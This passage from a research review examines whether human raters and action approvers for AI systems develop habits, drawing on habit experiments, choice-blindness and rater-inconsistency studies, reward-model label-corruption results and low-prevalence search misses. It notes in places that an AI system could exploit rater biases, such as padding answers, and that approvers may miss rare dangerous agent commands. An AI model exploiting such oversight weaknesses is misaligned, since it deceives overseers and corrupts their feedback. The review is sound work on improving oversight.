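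The next stage used the forced-response method. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, leaving them 0 to 1.2 seconds to prepare. With less than about 0.3 seconds, they could only guess. With between about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, people who had practised for four days often pressed the key that used to be correct. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate answer became possible, they made this error 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. In the next 0.3 seconds, the difference shrank to 7 points.

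The team explained the pattern as a race. The old response becomes ready at time T_A after the symbol appears, and the new one at a later time, T_B. Both times vary from trial to trial. When the tone forces people to act, at time *t*, they give whichever response is ready, and the new response replaces the old one if both are. Leaving guesses aside:

P(old response) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose, for illustration, that after 0.4 seconds the old response is ready on 80% of trials and the new one on 30%. People will then give the old response whenever it is ready and the new one isn't, which is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of trials. If they wait until the new response is ready 99% of the time, they will give the old one on at most 1% of trials, even though it is still prepared on every trial. After four days of practice, this model fitted 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit. After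 minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted better for 21 of them.

The race also suggests that practice could matter both by creating the old response and by making it ready sooner, which would lengthen the time during which people can give it by mistake. Hardwick and colleagues found that more practice made the old response available earlier. It is less clear how much this increases habitual responding, since Molinero and colleagues cite evidence that people don't express habits much more after several weeks of training than after a few days.

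A habit can slow people down even when they make the right choice. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026), 33 people fed cookies to two cartoon aliens over three days. Some cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as others in the first two sessions. When the usual prize became worthless and people had to switch to the other alien, they lost more speed and accuracy with the cookies they had practised most. The researchers add that an independent, preregistered study had already replicated the loss of speed. This slowing is probably the most consistent sign that repetition has a lasting effect on people.

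*Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (Oh and Collins, 2025) found that extra practice can have a visible effect within an hour, even when nobody is forced to answer early. Students learned which keys moved a character through a maze. They did 200 or 600 trials under one rule, learned a second rule that swapped the keys in two places, then switched unpredictably between the two. Oh and Collins measured how much more often people slipped into the well-practised rule than out of it. Among responses made between half a second and one second, this bias was 17 percentage points larger in the group with more practice. Among those made between 2.5 and 3 seconds, the difference was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

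Most of that difference arose because the group with more practice made fewer mistakes under the old rule. When the new rule applied, their mistaken use of the old one rose by only about 6 points, which could have been chance. So practice made people better at the familiar task, but it may not have made them worse at the new one.

The researchers also excluded 70 of the 143 people with otherwise usable data, because they had missed too many trials, failed to learn the second rule, or taken shortcuts such as alternating between the two likely keys. Excluding them makes sense in a study of habit, but it means the result describes people who were trying. People who alternate keys to get through an experiment are satisficing, and in a rating job their answers might go into the dataset.

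*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found the effect again in a longer series of seven experiments with the same approach. According to its abstract, the effect was reliable only when the task included features meant to let people relax their control, such as several steps per trial and a chance to correct mistakes. Time pressure may therefore be one of several ways to reveal a habit.

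### The same training, two different tests

Hardwick's method combined time pressure with remapping, whereas the failed experiments mostly used devaluation. Either the time pressure or the remapping could explain why he found habits and others didn't. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, separates these explanations by giving people the same training and the same time pressure, then testing them with either remapping or devaluation.

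Participants played a character called Sam, who wanted to meet people and spend time in nature. Four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, each offered one or the other. For each building, participants had to learn whether Sam should phone or cycle there. A correct answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 5. Everyone did 1,440 training trials over six sessions and got about 96% of them right.

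In the seventh session, 29 people took a devaluation test. They learned that Sam was now bored with, for example, nature, and that they should stop responding to the two buildings that led to it. Another 28 people took a remapping test, in which two buildings had switched between telephone and bicycle. Both groups had to respond on the third of three tones and had 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

Time pressure had a large effect in the remapping test. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, people got 89% of the unchanged buildings right but only 64% of the changed ones. Compared with that range, the rate of old responses was 19 percentage points lower when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and 27 and 28 points lower in the two longer ranges. Even with the most time, people were about 8 points less accurate on the changed buildings than on the unchanged ones.

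In the devaluation test, by contrast, responses to the unwanted outcome rose by 4 to 7 points, rather than falling, when people had more time. Much of the rise came from two participants who did the opposite of what the instructions asked. Another reason was that people in a great hurry often didn't respond at all. In the shortest time range they withheld 83% of responses to the unwanted outcome, as they should have, but also about 22% of responses to the outcome Sam still wanted.

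To correct for this, the researchers calculated a habit index:

Habit index = 1 − (share of responses to the wanted outcome − share of responses to the unwanted outcome)

The index is 0 for someone who always responds for the wanted outcome and never for the unwanted one, and 1 for someone who responds equally often for both. It started at 0.38 and fell by between 0.03 and 0.06 with more time, so people became slightly less habitual. The equivalent index for remapping started at 0.50 and fell by between 0.32 and 0.41, at least five times as much.

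How clearly habits show therefore depends heavily on the kind of test, even when the training is identical. People can avoid the old response in the devaluation test by doing nothing, but in the remapping test they have to replace it with another response. A rater who compares two answers usually has to pick one, so her position is closer to the remapping test, where habits showed more clearly.

The experiment had no group with minimal training, so some of the errors under time pressure may have come from the difficulty of using any new rule quickly. Hardwick and colleagues did test people with minimal practice, who showed no surge of old responses. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that practice and time pressure combine to produce errors.

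The devaluation group also partly forgot why they were responding. They correctly matched 93% of the buildings to nature or people before training and 79% after six sessions, although their choices between telephone and bicycle were still nearly perfect. Because the training rewarded them for the right action, they could earn every point without remembering what Sam got out of it. The researchers corrected their mistakes before the final test, but people who had remembered less still tended to distinguish less between the wanted and unwanted outcomes.

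No group waited the same number of days without training, so ordinary forgetting could explain the loss. The loss would still matter if it also happens in rating. A rater could remember that longer answers usually earn approval but forget that the aim was completeness. She would then choose a padded answer deliberately, because she only partly remembered the goal.

### Load, stress and tiredness

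Habits seem to show when people have too little time to override them. Anything else that weakens deliberate control, such as a second task, stress or a long day, could plausibly have the same effect, but the evidence for this is weaker.

People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, seem to plan more. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, working memory correlated at about 0.41 with reliance on model-based learning, in which people work out the consequences of their actions. This comparison between people doesn't show what happens when one person has more to keep in mind.

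Experiments that give people a second task have had inconsistent results. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, distraction during training did not increase habits, although it had in earlier studies. A fivefold increase in training made no difference either. The researchers suggest that their distraction was too easy. Because they distracted people during learning, the experiment tested whether mental load helps habits form. For a rater who already has habits and must apply twelve criteria at once, the question is whether load stops her overriding them.

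Schwabe and Wolf showed in 2009 that people under acute stress were less sensitive to devaluation, according to Oh and Collins. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the stress may have weakened goal-directed control rather than strengthened habits.

The evidence on longer-lasting stress is mixed. Pool's and Gera's teams both reported that people who scored higher on questionnaires about worry and anxiety were more likely to keep responding for the devalued snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues failed to replicate this link among 105 students. Their result doesn't refute the earlier findings, because their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction and they combined the questionnaires somewhat differently to measure stress.

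None of these experiments set out to tire people and then test their habits. They treat tiredness mainly as a possible source of error. Oh and Collins subtracted random errors from their measure because people who do three times as many trials may make more of them through fatigue. An earlier version of *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* argues that fatigue couldn't explain the effect of practice, because a tired person should also do badly a second or two later, and by then the difference had largely gone. That is a good reason to believe the effect of practice, but we learn little from it about the effect of tiredness.

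In the formula that combines value and habit, tiredness could matter without making any habit stronger. In the earlier example, the shorter answer was better by 1 point, the weight on value was 3 and the weight on habit was 2. Suppose tiredness halves the weight on value to 1.5 and changes nothing else.

| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Rater without a habit picks the better, shorter answer | 95% | 82% |
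| Rater with a strong habit of picking longer answers does so | 73% | 38% |

Tiredness lowers the first rater's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the second's by 35, although the habit is the same in both columns. The halving is an assumption, and tiredness might also weaken the influence of habit and make people erratic. An employer could distinguish these possibilities by checking which pairs the extra mistakes are on. If tired raters fall back on habit, the extra mistakes should mostly be on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If they're just erratic, they should also miss more of the pairs in which the longer answer is better.

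### What a rater should be expected to do

A rater who has picked the longer answer thousands of times should mostly adapt when new guidelines say that length doesn't count, provided she understands the change, remembers what the ratings are for and has enough time. This prediction is fairly safe if she has had only a few days of practice, because researchers in several laboratories have failed to make people inflexible with that much training. It is less safe after months of practice, because no one has tested people with that much training in this way.

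If the rater has to choose before she has finished thinking, she will probably lean towards the longer answer. The direction of this effect is well supported, but its size in rating work is unknown, because the laboratory effect mostly disappears within about a second and a rating can take minutes. Her errors should also be concentrated in pairs where the shorter answer is better.

When two answers are about equally good, a rater may slightly favour the longer one even if the guidelines haven't changed. The evidence comes from one large study of simple shapes, and the effect was small. But near-ties are probably common when a developer compares two answers from the same model, so even a small effect could matter.

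Tiredness, stress and a long list of criteria should make a rater rely more on habit, if they weaken deliberate control more than they weaken habit. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding. A tired rater may simply make more mistakes of every kind, which would add noise to the data without giving an AI system anything consistent to exploit.

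## Whether rating AI outputs becomes habitual

The habits in Hardwick's experiment mostly faded within a second, while Google's contractors reported having three to five minutes per task. So a rater should have overridden any habit long before submitting her judgement.

This objection is strong if people suppress their habits whenever they have a moment to think, but weaker if habits take months of practice to form. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) consider both possible in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*.

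The objection also assumes that the habit lies in the final click. Before clicking, a rater makes many smaller choices, such as which answer to read first, which claim to look up and when to stop looking, and each takes less than five minutes. A rater who always compares the headings, checks one fact and stops could spend four minutes on the task even if every step were routine. The more plausible worry is therefore that raters form habits about what to look for and how.

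### Habits of aim

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people can choose a goal out of habit and then plan carefully how to reach it. A journalist, for example, starts most days with the same goals: find out what has happened, talk to the editor, and get interviews. She doesn't need to work out each time that interviews are useful, but she has to plan differently to interview a president than to interview a dissident.

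They tested this with a game in which people chose between numbered options. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and the other two usually led to a red one. Every option also had the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead. Suppose a player picks option 1, lands on green and wins a prize. The prize contains no information about the blue screen, and option 1 is no more likely than the others to lead to green again, so someone who plans has no reason to change their choices. Someone who repeats rewarded actions will pick option 1 more often, but not option 3.

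Players became more likely to pick option 3. It resembled option 1 only in usually leading to blue, so the prize must have strengthened the players' aim of reaching blue.

A rater who has done well on hundreds of programming questions by looking for the more complete answer may do the same with a message from someone in distress, where a short and kind reply would be better. Even if she took all the time she had, compared the two replies closely and listed what each left out, she would not be deliberating in the sense that matters for rating, because she would be checking the replies against the wrong standard.

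However, the game shows that reward can strengthen an aim, not that people keep pursuing an aim after it has become worthless, which Dickinson's definition of habit requires. Another possible explanation for the results of experiments like this one is that people link several actions into a sequence and then deliberately choose the whole sequence. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to distinguish these explanations and found that people did both. Either would be a problem in rating. For example, a rater could deliberately start the sequence "skim the first answer, skim the second, compare their length, click" and then complete it without thinking.

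Ballard and colleagues tested more directly whether an aim can become a habit. Their 86 participants watched a field of moving, coloured shapes, and a symbol on each trial indicated whether to judge colour, shape or direction of movement. Correct judgements of one feature earned a reward 85% of the time, while correct judgements of the other two earned one 15% of the time. After six blocks of 96 trials and a short break, participants did two more blocks, knowing that they could no longer earn rewards.

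People were still slightly better at the rule that had earned higher rewards, responding 1.7% faster and with 15% higher odds of a correct answer. But switching away from it took no longer than switching between the other two rules, and people followed those rules just as accurately when they alternated with it.

So reward made an aim easier to pursue without making people inflexible, at least within one session. This counts against the idea that raters get trapped in an aim, though the experiment may have made it too easy to stay flexible, because the symbol reminded people on every trial which rule to apply. A rater weighing accuracy, tone and completeness usually has to decide without a reminder which matters most for each pair, so a habitual aim would have more opportunity to affect her choice.

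### Which faults come to mind

An AI's answer can have many kinds of errors, such as a wrong dose, an invented reference, a missing exception or an unchallenged false premise. No rater can check for all of them, so she checks for whichever ones occur to her.

*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 3,972 people on how options come to mind. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food they had considered, including those they rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

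People mostly thought of food they liked. Of the foods they listed, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below. General liking predicted which foods came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Across the experiments, people then chose among the options they had thought of based on what mattered in the present situation.

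This may be the best reply to the objection about time, because past value still shaped the participants' thinking even though they had half a minute. The design also resembles a devaluation test, since the surgery made many favourite foods temporarily worthless. Morris and colleagues describe the process as a kind of "habit of thought". If it carries over to rating, a rater will think of the faults that were worth looking for in the past and consider those properly, but it won't occur to her to check for a new kind.

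More time should help somewhat, because people reported considering more options when they had longer. They typically considered between two and four. Considering so few isn't laziness, because when Morris and colleagues simulated a person with 1,000 possible actions and limited time, the best strategy was to recall between 2 and 12 actions with good track records and evaluate only those. The exception was when past value was a perfect guide, in which case it was best to act on it directly.

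There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. People reported their thoughts from memory and may have forgotten some unappealing options. The finding also applies to open-ended searches. A rater comparing two answers has both on the screen, so the finding bears on how she looks for faults, not on which answers she considers.

A familiar idea can also keep people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, describe the classic demonstration by Abraham Luchins, in which people used jugs of different sizes to measure out a quantity of water. After solving five problems with one method, many participants declared the next problem impossible because it needed a different method. People who hadn't done the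 first five found that method easily.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in chess experts. They gave the experts a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The experts found the familiar checkmate and then reported that they were looking for a faster one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. When the researchers changed the position so the familiar checkmate no longer worked, other experts found the three-move solution.

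Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 experts and 17 club-level novices up to three minutes per chess position and tracked their eyes. In one position, eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move, which was good but not the best. They kept looking at that part of the board until they decided, whereas the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it. Across all four positions, experts spent an average of 52 seconds looking at the corner that contained the familiar move.

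A familiar response influenced these players for far longer than a second, and expertise didn't protect them. If raters are similar, a pharmacist should notice when the answer she would normally pick contains a dangerous dose, but she may overlook that the other answer is slightly better. However, the comparison between good moves and blunders is weak because the familiar move was good in only one position. That position always came before the three where it was a blunder, so the players may have grown warier.

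The Einstellung effect isn't a habit in the strict sense, because the players still wanted to win and the familiar move still helped them win. Some of those who chose it may have been satisficing, or settling for a move that was good enough. That can't explain Bilalić's experts, who reported that they were still searching. They didn't know that their attention had stayed on the first idea, and a rater could presumably make the same mistake while trying to be thorough.

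### Raters without a settled preference

The experiments on aims and attention explain how a slow judgement could still be routine. It is harder to establish whether rating AI outputs does become routine, because the researchers who have studied raters were mostly investigating other questions.

A habit should make a rater's judgements of the same item more alike. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found many cases where a rater's judgements differed widely. They searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once on a scale of 0 to 100. In the first, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points, and they sorted these cases by what seemed to have gone wrong.

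| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference (a non-attitude) | 25 | A chatbot returns a greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A chatbot repeats the prompt word for word | 47 and 1 |
| A real preference, not yet firm | 1 | A chatbot agrees with a political judgement | 63 and 85 |

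The second row fits what Morris and colleagues found. A neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which the rater thinks of first.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and in 16.7% of comparisons a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rephrased version.

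A habit would produce consistent scores, but a rater who gives a greeting 10, then 50, then 100 has no settled response to it. We can't tell from the figures how common this is, because the team selected the 44 cases for their conflicting scores. The sorting is also partly circular. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another, but a rater who was satisficing might also have entered any number to get past such a dull item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. That makes inattention less likely, but a person can pay attention and still decide that a greeting isn't worth much thought.

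Inconsistent raters were more lenient, which seems to be the finding closest to a shared habit. Raters with above-average inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. This leniency is why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts.

This could happen even if raters have no tendency towards leniency. Suppose a prompt deserves a harm score of 80. A careful rater gives it 80 every time. Another rater gives it 80 half the time and otherwise enters a random number between 0 and 100, which averages 50. Her average score is 65, which is 15 points too low. Random answers pull scores towards the middle of the scale, so they make harmful prompts look less harmful. This explanation works only if most of the prompts deserve high scores. If it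 is right, an AI system would be penalised less for harmful outputs, but the raters' mistakes wouldn't give it a particular cue to learn.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found another sign that raters' preferences can be shallow. It adapted a psychological method for studying choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps what they chose for what they rejected. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and they missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

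Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed an answer labeled as the one the person had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting him with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Other participants gave reasons that matched the answer they had actually chosen, as if they remembered it but hadn't realised that the page had changed.

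This result does not show that 91% of ratings are unreliable, because the participants had made their choices before the swap and ordinary rating systems don't secretly swap answers. To object, participants had to remember an answer that was no longer on the screen and be willing to tell the researcher that the page was wrong. Some probably noticed and kept quiet, since nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

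Wu's experiment didn't test habit either, because people have little chance to form one over 20 pairs. It mostly shows that people's preferences between such answers aren't very firm. Participants' choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. That could mean that the participants were careless or that many of the pairs were close to a tie.

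Habit can influence a choice more when the rater's preference is weak. Suppose, as before, that the formula combining value with habit strength gives value a weight of 3 and habit a weight of 2, and that habit strength is 0.995 in favour of longer answers. When the shorter answer is better by 1 point, value adds 3 in its favour and habit adds 1.99 in favour of the longer one, so the rater picks the longer one 27% of the time. When she has no preference, she picks the longer one 88% of the time. A habit, if raters have one, would therefore make the most difference on pairs where they have no settled preference, so the lack of settled preferences isn't really an alternative to the worry about habit.

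Position can also sway people's choices when they have little else to go on. Wu describes an old experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them gave position as a reason. They hadn't practised choosing this way, so the preference wasn't a habit. Developers can cancel the effect of position by showing answers in random order, as Wu did, but this doesn't work for length because an answer is the same length wherever it appears.

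### Errors that accuracy figures hide

A developer might hope to catch unreliable ratings when testing the reward model, usually by holding back some of the human choices and counting how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. Wu measured how sensitive this test is to corrupted ratings, using a well-known dataset of 160,800 comparisons. He swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, trained small reward models of two sizes on the result, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

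With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 30% swapped it was still above 61%, and it fell to chance only at 50%. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. In the smaller model it had halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and in the larger one when 33% were.

A short calculation explains the gap between the two measures. If raters prefer the better answer with probability *p*, and a share *s* of the labels is then swapped at random, the reward model learns from the probability

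p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3, p′ is 0.62. The reward model should then score the better answer only 0.49 points higher than the other, down from 1.39. But the better answer still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer does. p′ stays on the same side of ½ as *p* as long as *s* is below ½.

Wu's experiment therefore also understates the danger from habit, because errors in one direction can reverse a preference that random swaps only weaken. Suppose that the shorter of two answers is better and that raters who deliberate choose it 60% of the time. Swapping 30% of the labels at random still leaves it with a 54% majority. If raters instead pick the longer answer out of habit 30% of the time, the shorter one gets only 0.7 × 60% = 42%. The reward model would learn to prefer the worse answer, even though the habit changed only 18% of the labels.

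The accuracy test could easily fail to detect this. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the test pairs, a reward model that scores answers only by length is right 80% of the time. It would score even higher if the same habitual raters also supplied the test labels. Wu's test labels at least didn't include the errors he had added, but companies that collect training and test data from the same raters don't have that advantage.

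Random rating errors may also make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of them swapped, and to 0.29 with 30% swapped. This may be because subtler signs of quality are harder to learn from noisy data, so the model relies on what is easy to detect. The correlations are modest and come from a single dataset. But if the pattern is general, an AI system could gain from padding its answers even when its raters are careless and have no habit of favouring length.

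The damage also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest difference in score changed the smaller reward model's preference on 23% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest difference changed it on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all the labels at random. Habit should influence raters most on close pairs, where the errors it causes would do the most harm.

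Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose the answer it scored highest from a growing number of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then rated the chosen answers. Swapping half of the labels left no real signal to learn from, and the resulting model's choices were rated no better than answers picked at random. Yet the scores that model gave its own choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

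These results support the premise that ordinary quality checks miss the problem, although Wu could detect even 10% corruption with statistical tests. The tests required either several reward models trained side by side or one trained on labels known to be clean. A company could afford to train several models, and seeded items are a cheap way to get a small number of clean labels.

### Judgement over a session

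If repetition makes raters answer from habit, their judgement should change as they complete more items. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for such a change in an older type of data work. They paid 73 crowdworkers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and recorded the time and keystrokes each question took. They then counted signs of shortcuts, such as writing very quickly, copying phrases from the passage, or always putting the correct answer first.

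The number of questions a person had already written had almost no correlation with these signs (the averages were between −0.09 and 0.02, and none was statistically significant). The length of the passage didn't predict shortcuts either. Shortcuts did correlate with people's scores on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, so they seem to have depended more on the writer than on how many questions the writer had already written.

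This is evidence against a rapid slide into shortcuts, and it fits the laboratory studies in which a few days of practice failed to make people inflexible. It is weaker evidence about raters, because writing a question takes more invention than choosing between two answers, and each worker was supposed to write no more than 32. Practice could also have improved people's work while boredom worsened it, so that the two effects cancelled out. Malaviya and colleagues also measured behaviour that is closer to satisficing than to habit, since someone who copies a sentence to save time may be doing so deliberately.

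Repetition didn't seem to cause the shortcuts, but they still affected the models. A model trained on questions from the third of writers who took the most shortcuts overall answered 83.4% of the other writers' questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that direct evidence about how raters' states affect preference rating "remains limited". Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could affect preference ratings in two ways. The same workers may move between that work and preference rating, in which case their judgements should depend on what they were doing before. Or the preference task may itself include distressing prompts, for instance about self-harm, in which case judgements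 should drift during a session as those prompts accumulate.

They also say their hypothesis would be weaker if ratings stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, AI model version and guideline changes, or if individual raters showed no drift within a session. Drift that persisted after those controls and followed raters' exposure to distressing material would strengthen it.

An audit of this sort could also test for habit, but drift alone wouldn't be enough to show it, because several explanations predict some change. The table shows what each predicts for a rater who judges pairs of answers for several months.

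| Explanation | Over the months | Late in a shift compared with the next morning | When the same pair comes up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of picking longer answers | More and more errors on pairs in which the shorter answer is better | Errors still there in the morning | Usually the same choice |
| Tiredness | No lasting trend | More errors late in the shift, fewer in the morning | Choice may change late in a shift |
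| Satisficing | Changes when pay or deadlines change | Little difference if pay and deadlines are the same | Depends on how much she reads each time |
| No settled preference | No trend | Little difference | Often a different choice |

Habit and fatigue could produce similar patterns of error. If tiredness weakens deliberate control, a habit would show most clearly late in a shift and seem to fade overnight, so morning errors would be better evidence of habit than evening ones. The most useful test would repeat pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, leaving enough time for the rater to forget her first choice. If she got these pairs right in her first week but wrong in her sixth month, even when rested and unhurried, her errors would be hard to explain without habit, provided she could still state what the guidelines ask for.

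An analyst would also have to know which judgements came from the same person, but preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater. Without that information, an analyst can still detect a sudden shift across all raters, such as one that follows a change in the guidelines. But raters start work at different times and would form habits at different speeds, so a gradual change in each rater could leave the overall average almost flat.

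## Repeated approvals and rare errors

If habit affects oversight at all, it is most likely to do so when the same response is almost always right and the person's job is to catch the rare exceptions. Someone approving a coding agent's actions can guess that the next one is harmless, because nearly all of them are. A rater screening a chatbot's answers for dangerous advice can make a similar guess when only one in several hundred contains any. By contrast, a rater comparing two answers can't know in advance which will be better.

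### Targets that are rarely there

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images made to look like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that false alarms, in which people reported a tool that wasn't there, also became rarer when fewer images contained a tool.

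This trade-off suggests that people could still recognise a tool but wanted more evidence before they reported one. Signal detection theory measures the ability to recognise a target separately from the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting it. *H* is the share of targets a person reports, and *F* is the share of harmless items they report by mistake. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

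Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes targets from everything else. The criterion is their decision threshold, and the higher it is, the more reluctant they are to report a target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data.

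People's threshold for reporting a target rose more when they learned after each search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. In some tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more things as targets. It isn't obvious whether an approver's situation counts as one with feedback. Nobody tells her whether her decisions were right, but whenever she allows a command and the work continues, she gets something close to a confirmation.

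The effect also seems to occur in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't recognise the added cases, and only about 1% of the cases they saw in that period showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

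The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be chance. With these rates, the formulas give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, which is the expected shift. But they also give a lower sensitivity in the clinic (1.37) than in the session (1.79). The radiologists may have read more carefully when they knew they were in a study, so rarity might not account for the whole difference between the clinic and the session.

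Dangerous commands may be much rarer than 1%. Players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Someone who expects danger to be rare has good reason to want strong evidence of it. This higher threshold isn't a habit, since she would presumably lower it if she learned that an agent had started to misbehave. But some of the misses do look like slips of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among toys, birds and clothing, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. Over 1,000 searches with tools in only 2% of the images, people who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of the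 tools. Those who could missed 27% at first, but only 10% after their corrections.

These people had noticed the tool, but had already pressed the key for "absent", even though the experimenters had warned them not to give that answer automatically. This resembles Hardwick's experiment, in which a practised response was ready before the correct one. However, the volunteers spent less than three seconds on each search, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted such slips could explain the errors of radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds. An approver can answer a prompt in a second, so she may be more like the volunteers. She may also be unable to undo a command once it has run.

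A third explanation is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. After one in four searches, participants were asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. It also slowed correct "absent" answers, whereas an over-practised key press should be fast.

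The team was surprised that mind wandering explained so much, and still thinks rarity has some effect of its own. The evidence on mind wandering is also correlational, because the experiment varied how common the targets were but not how much people's minds wandered.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Repetition can also weaken attention to the prompt through habituation, a decreasing response to a stimulus that keeps recurring, as when someone stops hearing a clock tick. Habituation is a different process from habit. In an appendix to their study of computer warnings, Vance and colleagues describe habituation as learning that doesn't depend on pairing the stimulus with anything else, such as a consequence. Both processes could affect the same approver, who would stop reading the prompt because of habituation and click "allow" out of habit.

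Habituation to warnings starts quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), a brain-imaging study, found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people over five days of scans. Their eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

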